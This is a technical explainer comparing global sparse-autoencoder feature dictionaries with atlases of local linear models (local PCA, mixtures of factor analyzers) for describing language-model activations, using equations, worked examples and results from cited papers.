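# Mixtures of local linear models as alternatives to one global feature dictionary

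## Global dictionaries and local linear models

A mixture of local linear models divides the space of data points into regions and fits a separate flat approximation (a line, a plane, or the higher-dimensional equivalent) in each one. Statisticians have had such models since the 1990s. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent, have recently begun to fit them to large language models. The standard method in interpretability instead uses a single list of directions to describe every internal state.

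A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of d numbers. Its layers then revise that vector. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, writes the revision at layer ℓ as a sum:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \Delta_{\text{attn}}^{(\ell)} + \Delta_{\text{ff}}^{(\ell)}$$

The attention update Δ_attn brings in information from other tokens, while the feedforward update Δ_ff processes each token separately. Because each layer only adds to the running total, researchers call that total the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token, so it is a point in d-dimensional space. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used as a test bed, d is 768. In many models with seven or eight billion parameters, it is 4,096.

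### One dictionary for every activation

Individual neurons in a network rarely have one clear meaning. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

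A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions from a large sample of activations. It learns M of them, with M much larger than d, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of only a few. Most of the comparisons with local methods use the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, define with two equations:

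$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here x is the activation and b_pre is a learned offset, which the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The encoder matrix W_enc has M rows and produces one score per dictionary direction. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has M columns, each a dictionary direction, or feature. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore the offset plus k columns, each multiplied by its score. Training minimises only the squared distance between x and x̂. Earlier SAEs had no TopK step and instead added a penalty on the sum of the scores, which pulled every active score towards zero and controlled the number of active features only indirectly.

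These dictionaries are large. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) uses 24,576 features for GPT-2 small, 32 times the dimension of the activation. Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million features for GPT-4.

The columns of W_dec are the same for every input, so when feature i is active, the decoder adds the same vector, scaled by z_i, whether the token comes from a recipe or a court judgment. Anyone who labels the feature therefore assumes that its direction means the same thing wherever it is active. Under this assumption, a researcher can label a feature once, search for it in any text, and compare its strength in two unrelated activations.

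A global dictionary also has known difficulty representing some concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) varied one concept at a time in a template sentence and examined the activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The activations for days of the week, temperatures, ages and colours formed curves and curved surfaces, with similar values close together. When the researchers moved activations between the centres for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the curve has some effect on behaviour. No single direction can represent a closed loop of seven days. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can cover the loop with several features, but Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) object in *From Directions to Regions* that the dictionary doesn't record that those features belong together,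 so someone has to find the group afterwards.

### Charts, atlases and the three choices

Geometers describe a curved surface with overlapping local coordinate systems. In the standard definition, which Mabrok applies to language models, a chart is an open piece of the surface together with a smooth, smoothly invertible map from that piece to an open region of k-dimensional space. The work on activations needs a looser meaning. A chart is a region of activation space together with the linear coordinates used inside it, and an atlas is a set of charts that together cover the data. In the plainest case chart j consists of a centroid μ_j, the mean vector that anchors it, and a matrix W_j with d rows and R columns. For an activation in that region,

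$$x \approx \mu_j + W_j z$$

where z holds R numbers. R is the rank of the chart, the number of coordinates it uses. A rank-10 chart of a 4,096-dimensional space thus describes an activation by naming the region and giving ten numbers.

In geometry, the charts of an atlas overlap, and a smooth map converts the coordinates of one chart into those of the next. The looser definition doesn't require this, so the third coordinate of one fitted chart may have no relation to the third coordinate of its neighbour, whereas feature 300 of a global dictionary is the same feature everywhere.

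The main methods for building an atlas differ in how they assign an activation to a chart, what linear model each chart uses, and whether the charts share parameters.

| Method | Assignment to a chart | Model inside the chart | Shared between charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Nearest centroid | The centroid alone (rank 0) | Nothing |
| Local PCA | Nearest centroid, in the simplest version | Centroid plus the R directions of greatest variance | Nothing |
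| Mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) | Posterior probability of each chart, given the activation | Centroid plus R directions, with a Gaussian distribution over the coordinates | The noise variances |
| Routed SAE | A learned router | A small SAE, the expert | An offset vector |

k-means is the limiting case: it replaces every activation with the mean of its cluster and discards the rest. Local PCA keeps some of what k-means throws away, by running principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variance) separately in each cluster. MFA turns the same picture into a probability model, so that an activation near a border can belong partly to two charts. Shafran and colleagues train it with up to 32,000 charts and give all of them rank 10.

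The routed SAE fits the scheme less neatly. Each expert uses a few features from its own dictionary for each activation, so it is linear only for a fixed selection of features and has no single rank. The routed SAE is closer to a global dictionary divided among experts.

### How to measure a reconstruction

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between x and x̂. It depends on the magnitude of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. One minus that ratio is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a method that only matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

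A small error can still fall on exactly the part of the activation that the model needs. To check, researchers run the model, replace the activation with its reconstruction partway through, and record the loss on next-token prediction. The fraction of loss recovered compares this with the loss of the untouched model and with the loss after setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

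Zeroing the residual stream damages a model's predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4 recovers 98.2 per cent by this formula, yet Gao and colleagues report that GPT-4 with that reconstruction in place predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Small differences between methods that score in the high nineties can therefore be important.

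L0 is the average number of dictionary directions active per activation. For a TopK SAE, it is k. L0 does not fit charts well, because a rank-10 chart describes an activation with both ten coordinates and a choice of region. Counting only the coordinates leaves out the choice of region, which can carry about 15 bits when there are 32,000 regions.

Good reconstruction is also not enough to make a description useful, though a useful description needs it. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature could reconstruct every activation perfectly and have no interesting structure. The same is true of k-means with enough centroids, since both would then work as lookup tables.

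### Evidence for local structure

Activations cluster, and in much of the network they cluster by word. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) cut off Wikipedia passages at a chosen noun and collected the activation at that noun from every layer of Qwen3-8B. They held the sample at 10,000 passages, varied the number of different nouns, and measured the fraction of an activation's nearest neighbours that came from the same noun. In early and middle layers the fraction was close to 1 in every condition. In the last layers it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples, still far above chance. Earlier, *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* reported isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds in contextual embeddings. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding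 Space* (2021) found that the clusters do not all share the same dominant directions, which matters most for charts because otherwise one PCA would be enough for the whole space.

Within a neighbourhood, activations seem to vary in far fewer than d independent directions. Mabrok estimates the intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of these directions) at 1 to 3 per cent of d in six models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. *Less is More* (2025) measures it locally and finds that it differs from region to region, which suggests that a uniform rank will be too small for some charts and larger than necessary for others. But local estimates depend on the scale and the dataset, so a model has no single local dimension to use as R. Osman and colleagues show that an estimate from a small neighbourhood reflects how one word varies with context, while an estimate from a large one reflects how different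 words lie relative to each other. They also found that nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in a naive comparison, but a lower one when the number of distinct words and their frequencies were matched.

Separate evidence comes from input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before any layer acts on them. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether these vectors lie on one smooth surface of limited curvature. For each token, they counted the other tokens within distance r. On a smooth n-dimensional surface, this count grows roughly as r to the power n, so a plot of log count against log radius is a straight line with slope n. A statistically significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold. A significant increase is also evidence against a fibre bundle, a more permissive structure in which the apparent dimension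 may fall but not rise as the radius grows.

Tests at the 0.001 significance level rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma-7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral-7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia-6.9B. That is about one token in a thousand, and the weaker fibre-bundle hypothesis was rejected at far fewer, with none in Pythia. A single irregular point is enough to violate the manifold hypothesis, but these rejections alone would be weak evidence against using a smooth model as an approximation. The spread of local dimensions is stronger evidence. A manifold should have one dimension throughout, but the small-radius estimates for the middle half of GPT-2's tokens range from 20 to 531. Llemma-7B is a difficult case for any approach because its small-radius quartiles are all 4,096, the full dimension of the space, and the median drops to 11 only at larger radii.

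### Whether separate charts are the remedy

None of this establishes that an atlas is the right response. Robinson and colleagues state that their test can reject smoothness but cannot identify what structure is there instead. A sharp cusp, for example, would still be a cusp inside a small flat chart. Their data also come from the input embeddings, while the atlases cover activations from later layers. Mabrok takes the finding to concern only layer 0 and models everything after it as a smooth manifold, citing estimates of dimension and curvature that are consistent with one. Robinson and colleagues partly answer this with a theorem that gives conditions under which irregularities survive through a generic transformer to its output. Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B meet those conditions even on the stricter dimension estimates. Neither side has run the neighbourhood test on middle-layer activations,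 which would decide the matter.

Li and Sarwate (2025) made the most direct attempt to find separate strata in activations. In *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, they trained seven small dictionaries with a gating network on last-layer embeddings of 500 texts from each of several sources. The resulting groups needed between 2 and 16 principal components to cover 75 per cent of their variance, depending on the model and the group. But the researchers fixed the number of groups at five in advance, so the procedure could not have found only one, which weakens the result as evidence for separate strata.

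Clustering by word is also only partly useful. An atlas that gives the word "in" its own chart captures real structure, but the researcher could already see that structure in the input.

A global dictionary may also be able to represent curves. Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways. A fixed group of features can span the flat subspace that contains the curve, with all of them varying together as the activation moves along it. Alternatively, different features can each cover a short stretch of the curve, which is called tiling. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that tiling slightly lowers an SAE's loss on a toy circle, so training can favour it. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues find a blend of the two, with redundant features of mixed selectivity. They keep the global dictionary and then search it for groups of features whose activity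 is correlated or anti-correlated. They acknowledge that mixed selectivity makes this search unreliable, but consider it the best option until there is a better decomposition.

The analysis by Bhalla and colleagues also shows what may be the hardest problem for an atlas, which is the number of charts it needs when concepts combine. They model an activation as a sum of points from several manifolds, such as one each for date, sentiment and topic, though they use this as a working abstraction and do not claim that real networks obey it. Suppose each of the three manifolds needs ten flat pieces. A dictionary can cover them separately with thirty pieces in all, but an atlas that assigns each activation to one chart may need a chart for every combination, or a thousand charts. The atlas needs few extra charts if concepts mostly stay in their own regions of activation space, but the number grows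 exponentially with the number of concepts present if they combine freely.

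## Local PCA: dividing activations into regions and fitting a plane to each

Local PCA is the simplest mixture of local models in which each region has its own coordinates. It alternates between clustering the activations and running principal component analysis on each cluster. Its two main settings are the number of regions K and the rank R of the plane fitted to each. It does well on curved data that varies in only a few directions, but poorly on data in which independent parts combine freely.

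### The algorithm

Kambhatla and Leen (1997), in *Dimension Reduction by Local Principal Component Analysis*, developed the method for speech and images. Kambhatla (1996), in *Local Models and Gaussian Mixture Models for Statistical Data Processing*, sets it out in full:

1. Pick K data points at random as the starting centroids, and give each one an arbitrary set of R perpendicular directions.
2. Assign every data point to the chart whose plane rebuilds it with the smallest error.
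3. Move each centroid μ_k to the mean of the points in its chart. Compute the covariance matrix of those points and take its R leading eigenvectors, the directions of greatest variance, as the columns of W_k.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average error stops falling by more than a small fraction.

The code for a new activation x is the number of its chart together with the R coordinates z = W_kᵀ(x − μ_k). Because the columns of W_k are perpendicular and have length one, the squared error of chart k has a simple form:

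$$e_k(x) = \lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2 - \lVert W_k^\top (x-\mu_k)\rVert^2$$

This is the squared distance from x to the centroid, minus the part of that distance that lies within the plane.

Neither step can raise the average error. Step 2 reassigns a point only if another plane reconstructs it better, and PCA finds the best-fitting plane for the points in each chart. The procedure therefore converges, but a different random start might have given a better solution. The same is true of k-means, for which finding the best solution is NP-hard.

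The simpler version assigns each activation to its nearest centroid. It runs k-means to completion before fitting any planes, so the planes don't affect where the regions lie. In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) builds charts this way for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using activations on prose and code, and then has to fit separate maps to translate coordinates between neighbouring charts.

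### Nearest centroid or best plane

The two assignment rules can assign the same point to different charts. Suppose chart A has its centroid at (0, 0), chart B has its centroid at (10, 1), and both have rank 1, with a horizontal line through the centroid as their "plane". The point (10, 0.1) is 0.9 from B's centroid and about 10 from A's, so the nearest-centroid rule assigns it to B. But the point is 0.1 from A's line and 0.9 from B's, so the reconstruction rule assigns it to A.

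The reconstruction rule ignores distance along the plane, which makes sense if the only aim is a small error, since the coordinates record that distance anyway. But a chart is then no longer a neighbourhood. Kambhatla notes that its region may fall into disconnected pieces, and two distant clusters that lie along one line can end up in the same chart. This is a reason to prefer the nearest centroid when the aim is to label a chart by reading the tokens assigned to it.

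The centroid's position is also no longer unique. Moving μ_k anywhere within its plane leaves every reconstruction unchanged, because the coordinates compensate for the shift. Kambhatla derives this and uses the mean as one convenient solution among many. Under the nearest-centroid rule, moving the centroid in any direction can change which points are assigned to its region.

Kambhatla compared the two rules on two datasets. The speech data were spectra of twelve vowels, each described by 32 numbers, which the methods compressed to two. None of the test speakers appeared in the training data. The image data were 160 photographs of 20 people acting out eight emotions. He reduced each photograph to 50 principal components, which the methods then compressed to five. The table gives the share of variance left unexplained on test data, averaged over four random starts for the methods that use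 them. It also includes the best of the five-layer autoencoders he tried, which learn one curved coordinate system for all the data.

| Method | Speech error | Face error | Operations to encode one speech vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PCA | 0.443 | 0.463 | 158 |
| Best five-layer autoencoder | 0.439 | 0.327 | 1,360 |
| Local PCA, nearest centroid | 0.272 (50 charts) | 0.179 (20 charts) | 4,957 |
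| Local PCA, best plane | 0.230 (45 charts) | 0.173 (20 charts) | 87,939 |

Both forms of local PCA cut the error of global PCA by roughly 40 to 60 per cent, and the choice between them matters less. On speech, the best-plane rule has the lower error, by much more than the variation between random starts. On faces, the two rules differ by only 0.006, while results vary by about 0.05 either way. Kambhatla also trained the two versions differently, the nearest-centroid version one point at a time and the best-plane version on the whole dataset at once. He removed that difference in a version that finds charts by descending a tree of clusters. The best-plane rule still had the lower speech error there, 0.242 with 81 charts, against 0.259 with 225 charts for the nearest-centroid rule.

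The face results need more caution. With 120 training images and 20 charts, the average chart had six images, and a rank-5 plane can pass exactly through any six points. The atlas also stored 120 vectors (20 centroids and 100 directions), as many as there were training images. It did generalise to the 20 test images, but the single five-dimensional PCA it was compared with had far fewer parameters.

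Kambhatla and Leen's earlier paper, *Fast Non-Linear Dimension Reduction*, trained 50 charts on all 160 images and reported errors of 0.0009 for the nearest-centroid rule and 0.0017 for the best-plane rule, as shares of the average squared length of the data. At about three images per chart, errors this small mostly reflect memorisation. But the best-plane algorithm minimises exactly this error, so if its error is higher on the training data, it must have stopped at a poor local solution.

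The main practical difficulty is the computation needed for encoding. The best-plane rule has to try every plane, and Kambhatla's figure of 87,939 operations comes to nearly 2,000 per chart, about what it takes to project a 32-dimensional vector onto the 30 directions outside the plane. The formula for e_k(x) above uses the R directions inside the plane instead, which takes much less computation when R is small. Even so, 32,000 charts of rank 10 in a 4,096-dimensional space would require about 1.4 billion multiplications per activation, eleven times as many as the nearest-centroid rule. A tree with 32 branches at each of three levels can search 32,768 charts with only 96 comparisons, although a wrong choice at an early level can lead to a worse chart. Decoding takes little computation under either rule because it uses only one chart.

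Kambhatla also tried a third rule, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the centroid in units of the chart's spread in each direction. This rule is a natural choice for a Gaussian mixture, but it gave a higher reconstruction error than any of the schemes he reported, so a rule that suits a probability model can be a poor one for reconstruction.

### A circle, and how fast the error falls

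A circle is the easiest case in which to see what charts gain. Cut a unit circle into N equal arcs and replace each arc by its chord, the straight line between its ends. The error is greatest at the middle of the arc:

$$\text{greatest error} = 1 - \cos(\pi/N) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{2N^2}$$

Doubling N therefore reduces the maximum error to about a quarter. Local PCA improves on the chord by moving the line outwards so that it passes through the mean of the arc. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, we can also calculate the exact mean squared errors of local PCA and k-means. Because the total variance is 1, these errors are also the fractions of variance left unexplained.

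| Charts | Greatest error, chords | Mean squared error, local PCA of rank 1 | Mean squared error, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.293 | 0.0077 | 0.189 |
| 8 | 0.076 | 0.00052 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.019 | 0.000033 | 0.013 |

Each doubling of the number of regions cuts the squared error of local PCA by a factor of about 15 or 16, and that of k-means by a factor of only about 4. Local PCA with four regions has a lower squared error than k-means with sixteen.

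Canas, Poggio and Rosasco (2012), in *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats*, prove that this pattern holds for smooth manifolds in general. "k-flats" is another name for local PCA with the best-plane rule. Let m be the intrinsic dimension of the data, and let the planes have rank m as well. For large K, the mean squared errors shrink at least as fast as

$$E_{\text{k-means}} \propto K^{-2/m} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{k-flats}} \propto K^{-4/m}$$

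The exponent doubles because a smooth surface departs from its tangent plane only quadratically. At a distance r from the centre of a region, approximating a point by the centroid gives an error of about r, while approximating it by the plane gives an error of about r² times the curvature. The squared error therefore scales as r² for k-means and r⁴ for k-flats. Since the radius of a region shrinks as K^(−1/m), these become K^(−2/m) and K^(−4/m).

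The dimension of the space that contains the manifold does not appear in these rates, which is encouraging for activations with thousands of coordinates. The intrinsic dimension m does appear, and unless it is small, the error falls slowly as charts are added. To halve the squared error at these rates, k-flats needs 2^(m/4) times as many charts and k-means needs 2^(m/2) times as many. Mabrok's estimates would put m at roughly 8 to 23 in GPT-2 small. The factors for k-flats and k-means are 4 and 16 at m = 8, and about 54 and 2,900 at m = 23. Charts with coordinates therefore keep a large advantage over bare centroids, but past a certain point adding more charts is an inefficient way to improve either.

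Using more charts also requires more data. Canas and colleagues split the error on new points into an approximation error, which falls as K grows, and a statistical error, which comes from fitting K planes to a finite sample of n points. Their bound on the statistical error is proportional to K/√n. Choosing K to balance the two errors gives a bound on the total error of order n^(−2/(m+4)) for k-flats and n^(−1/(m+2)) for k-means. With m = 10, halving the bound takes 128 times as much data for k-flats and 4,096 times as much for k-means. These are upper bounds, so actual errors may fall faster.

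The statistical error can be large enough that adding regions increases the error on new points. Canas and colleagues give the example of two points drawn at random from a unit sphere in about 100 dimensions. A single centroid halfway between them has an expected squared error of about 1.5 on a new point, while placing a centroid on each sample raises the error to about 2. A researcher can guard against this by choosing K on held-out activations, which achieves nearly the same rates without knowing m in advance.

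The theory's bounds depend on curvature averaged over the whole manifold, so a small, sharply bent region has little effect on them, which is reassuring for language models. But the proofs assume a smooth manifold with the same dimension everywhere and planes whose rank matches that dimension. Robinson and colleagues' tests on token embeddings give reason to doubt the first assumption, at least at the input. If the planes' rank R is below the true dimension, the atlas has to cover the missing directions with additional charts, as k-means does.

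The circle example also overstates the advantage of charts, because the circle lies in a flat plane and a global PCA with two directions reconstructs it exactly. A TopK SAE can do the same with four features, pointing right, left, up and down, with two active at a time. If only one feature may be active, the SAE can only tile the circle, and its squared error with eight features is 0.050, the same as that of k-means. Local PCA with eight charts uses one coordinate instead of the two that the exact methods need, but it also needs a three-bit chart number. The saving is larger for a curve that bends through many dimensions, because a shared linear basis needs a direction for each dimension the curve spans, while each chart still needs only one.

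### When activations combine independent features

Now suppose that a layer has 1,000 features, each with a fixed direction, and that every activation is a weighted sum of any five of them. The features occur independently, so all combinations are possible. Each set of five directions spans its own five-dimensional subspace, and the number of such sets is

$$\binom{1000}{5} = \frac{1000\cdot 999\cdot 998\cdot 997\cdot 996}{120} \approx 8.25\times 10^{12}$$

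A global dictionary needs only the 1,000 directions, but an atlas of rank-5 charts needs one chart for each combination of five directions to rebuild every activation exactly. Even a billion training activations would be far too few to fit all these charts, since they would include at most one combination in 8,000. The largest mixture that Shafran and colleagues trained has 32,000 charts, which would cover about four combinations in a billion.

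An atlas with fewer charts can still approximate the activations, but poorly. If the features are perpendicular and always have the same strength, and the atlas has 1,000 charts of rank 10, one for each feature, then each chart's centroid reconstructs its own feature. The other four active features can be any of the remaining 999, and the chart's ten coordinates cover only about 1 per cent of those directions. The atlas therefore explains about a fifth of the variance, while a dictionary of the same 1,000 directions with five active explains all of it.

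Raising the rank lets each chart cover more combinations, because a chart contains every five-feature combination of the features it spans. The atlas needs at least as many charts as the total number of combinations divided by the number in one chart.

| Features spanned by one chart | Combinations inside it | Charts needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 8.25 trillion |
| 50 | 2.1 million | 3.9 million |
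| 100 | 75 million | 110,000 |
| 500 | 255 billion | 33 |

When the features are independent, the number of charts is manageable only at very high rank. At rank 500, an activation made of five features takes 500 coordinates to describe, and the atlas is almost a global PCA.

Local PCA works much better if features occur together in groups. Suppose the 1,000 features fall into 20 groups of 50, and the five features in any activation always come from the same group, as might happen if one group belonged to program code and another to legal prose. Twenty charts of rank 50 then cover every activation exactly. Features that could occur with almost any topic, such as sentiment or grammatical number, are most likely to break this pattern.

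Even in this favourable case, a chart's coordinates would not be the individual features. PCA chooses perpendicular directions and orders them by variance. If the 50 features in a group have similar variance, variance cannot distinguish their true directions from any rotation of them, so each coordinate may mix dozens of features. The chart and the dictionary would reconstruct the activation equally well, but only the dictionary would show which five features were present. Javidnia's charts have the same limitation. He uses PCA bases to compare charts, but he trains a second, overcomplete dictionary for each cluster to study how features interfere within a chart.

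An atlas can also share parts between its charts. Kambhatla's multi-stage version subtracts the nearest of 45 centroids from the input, then assigns the remainder to one of 45 further cells, each with its own plane. Every first-stage region uses the same second-stage cells, so 90 centroids and 45 planes give 2,025 combinations. This gave his lowest speech error, 0.208, compared with 0.230 for the ordinary version with 45 charts. On the faces, a version with 20 cells at each stage had an error of 0.240, compared with 0.173 for 20 ordinary charts. Sharing seems to help when the variation within different regions is similar, but two small datasets are not enough to establish this.

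### Precedents in image modelling

Image researchers faced the same choice long before language models. They could use sparse coding, the equivalent of the global dictionary, to rebuild a small patch of a photograph from a few entries in a shared list of patterns. The alternative, equivalent to the atlas, was a mixture of Gaussians, each with its own covariance matrix and therefore its own PCA basis.

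Zoran and Weiss (2011), in *From Learning Models of Natural Image Patches to Whole Image Restoration*, fitted 200 such Gaussians to 8-by-8-pixel image patches. The mixture gave unseen patches a higher likelihood than independent component analysis, a model with one shared set of directions, did, and it removed noise better. Their follow-up, *Natural Images, Gaussian Mixtures and Dead Leaves* (2012), found the mixture competitive with the strongest image models of the time.

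*Solving Inverse Problems with Piecewise Linear Estimators* (Yu, Sapiro and Mallat, 2012) explains why having fewer subspaces to choose from can be an advantage. A dictionary can represent trillions of subspaces with relatively few features, but sparse coding then has to select among them. When an image patch is noisy or has missing pixels, a slight change in the data can lead to a very different selection. A mixture chooses one PCA basis from a short list, so its estimate is more stable.

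This precedent applies only partly to language models. An 8-by-8 patch has 64 dimensions and is small enough that it often contains a single edge or texture, so assigning it to one region is reasonable. But a language model's activation may have to represent the current word, its grammatical role, the topic and the tone at once. Restoring a damaged patch is also a different task from explaining an intact activation.

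The advantage of local PCA in the earlier table depends on counting each coordinate as one unit, whatever its precision. In his compression experiments, Kambhatla instead measured speech and image codes in bits, with the coordinates of each chart reduced to a limited set of values. Plain clustering, which uses no coordinates, then generally gave the least distortion for a given number of bits.

Some of the benefit of an atlas can also come from recording which chart each input belongs to. Korman (2021), in *Atlas Based Representation and Metric Learning on Manifolds*, trained neural networks to encode images with several curved charts and a function that selects one of them. He started from SimCLR, which trains an encoder to give similar codes to altered versions of the same picture, and measured how accurately a linear classifier could recognise handwritten digits from the codes. With two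 coordinates, accuracy was 15.3 per cent for ordinary SimCLR, 75.1 with four charts and 90.4 with sixteen. With eight coordinates, sixteen charts raised accuracy only from 94.5 to 97.1 per cent.

Korman says the chart number adds just a few bits. But the four bits that identify one of sixteen charts could in principle identify the digit, since there are only ten, and he trained a separate classifier for each chart. The large gain at two coordinates may therefore come mostly from the chart assignment rather than the coordinates. The same ambiguity arises in a language model when a chart corresponds to a single word.

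### Two clusters and too many features

If the data consist of a few separate clusters, a sparse dictionary can use many features where a few would do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found this in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The name that the model should predict comes either first or second, so its position is a binary attribute. Sparse autoencoders trained on activations from the task tended to use far more than two features for such binary concepts, and the additional features had no clear interpretation. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting and reproduced it in toy models, which suggests that it is not specific to one task.

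Minimising reconstruction error can favour splitting clusters that have no internal divisions. For example, a mixture of two Gaussians may have round clusters far apart on opposite sides of the origin, with variance σ² in every direction around their centres. A TopK SAE with one active feature should ideally learn two features, one pointing at each cluster. If it has four, two can point towards each cluster, tilted slightly to either side of the centre so that each reconstructs half of the points. This reduces the leftover variance in the direction of the tilt by about 64 per cent, from σ² to (1 − 2/π)σ². More features allow further splits in other directions, and each one lowers the loss again.

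With the same noise, a local PCA with two charts of rank 1 instead keeps each cluster whole, and each chart's single coordinate captures all the variance in one direction. The chart number identifies the cluster a point came from, which is the only discrete fact about the data, and the coordinate describes the variation around that cluster's centre.

This success depends on having chosen two charts. A local PCA with four would also split the clusters, because dividing a cluster reduces the error in a direction that its plane does not cover. Testing on held-out data would not expose the mistake, since with enough samples the split lowers the error on new points as well. Reconstruction error alone therefore cannot determine the number of clusters, for either an SAE or an atlas. The likelihood of a probability model is a better guide, because once the model has one correctly fitted Gaussian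 for each cluster, dividing either Gaussian cannot improve the expected likelihood of new data.

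## Mixtures of factor analyzers

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) gives each chart a Gaussian distribution as well as a centroid and a plane. Local PCA has no such distribution, and under the best-plane rule every point on a chart's plane counts as perfectly described, however far it lies from the data. With an MFA, a researcher can calculate how probable an activation is, train all the charts together by maximising that probability, and use it to assign each activation to a chart.

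### A single factor analyzer

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden quantities, the factors. Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, start from a single analyzer for data with mean zero:

$$x = Wz + \epsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_R), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi)$$

The vector z holds R independent factors, each with mean zero and variance one. The matrix W has d rows and R columns, and its columns are the loadings. Loading j is the change in x when factor j rises by one unit. The noise ε has a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ, so each coordinate of x has its own noise variance, and the noise in one coordinate is independent of the noise in any other. Any correlation between two coordinates must therefore come from the factors. The covariance of x is

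$$C = WW^\top + \Psi$$

For example, if two-dimensional data has a single loading (2, 0) and a noise variance of 0.25 in both coordinates, the first coordinate has variance 2² + 0.25 = 4.25 and the second has variance 0.25.

PCA does not distinguish variation that several coordinates share from variation in a single coordinate. If one coordinate is very noisy, PCA will use one of its directions to capture that noise. Factor analysis can put the noise into Ψ and keep the loadings for correlations.

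### From one analyzer to a mixture

The mixture has K analyzers, or components. Each has its own centroid μ_k, its own loadings W_k and a weight π_k, the share of the data that it accounts for. All of them use the same noise matrix Ψ. To generate an activation, the model picks component k with probability π_k, draws R factors, and adds noise:

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon, \qquad C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$$

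The probability density of an activation is the weighted sum over components, and training maximises its logarithm, averaged over the data:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)$$

$$\log \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[d\log 2\pi + \log|C_k| + (x-\mu_k)^\top C_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k)\Big]$$

The last term is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centroid. The term log|C_k| penalises components that spread their probability over a large volume.

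Bayes' rule then gives the responsibility of component k, the probability that it produced x:

$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}$$

Given the component, the factors have a Gaussian distribution too. Its mean serves as the activation's coordinates in that chart:

$$\hat z_k = \big(I_R + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k\big)^{-1} W_k^\top \Psi^{-1}(x - \mu_k), \qquad \hat x_k = \mu_k + W_k \hat z_k$$

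The Gaussian over the factors also determines the centroid μ_k. In best-plane local PCA, any point on the plane would work equally well as the centroid, but in an MFA the density is highest at z = 0, so μ_k has to lie in the middle of the component's data. *Learning Mixtures of Nonparametric and Convolutional Measures on Effectively Low-dimensional Affine Spaces* (2026) notes that, by known results for Gaussian mixtures, models of this kind are identifiable up to a rotation of each component's loadings.

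### A worked example

Suppose component 1 has centroid (0, 0) and loading (2, 0), so it is a long ellipse along the horizontal axis. Component 2 has centroid (3, 0) and loading (0, 2), so it is an upright ellipse of the same size. The noise variance is 0.25 in each coordinate, and the two components have equal weights.

The point (2, 0) is 2 from the first centroid and only 1 from the second. But component 1 has a variance of 4.25 in the horizontal direction, while component 2 has only its noise variance, 0.25. The squared Mahalanobis distances are

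$$\frac{2^2}{4.25} \approx 0.94 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1^2}{0.25} = 4$$

The weights and the volumes are equal, so they cancel, and the responsibility of component 1 is

$$r_1 = \frac{e^{-0.94/2}}{e^{-0.94/2} + e^{-4/2}} \approx 0.82$$

The point's coordinate in component 1 is (2 × 2)/4.25 ≈ 0.94. This equals the squared distance only because the point lies exactly one loading from the centroid. Given the point, the factor has variance 1/17, so the coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.24, a measure of uncertainty that PCA does not provide. The reconstruction is 0.94 × (2, 0) = (1.88, 0).

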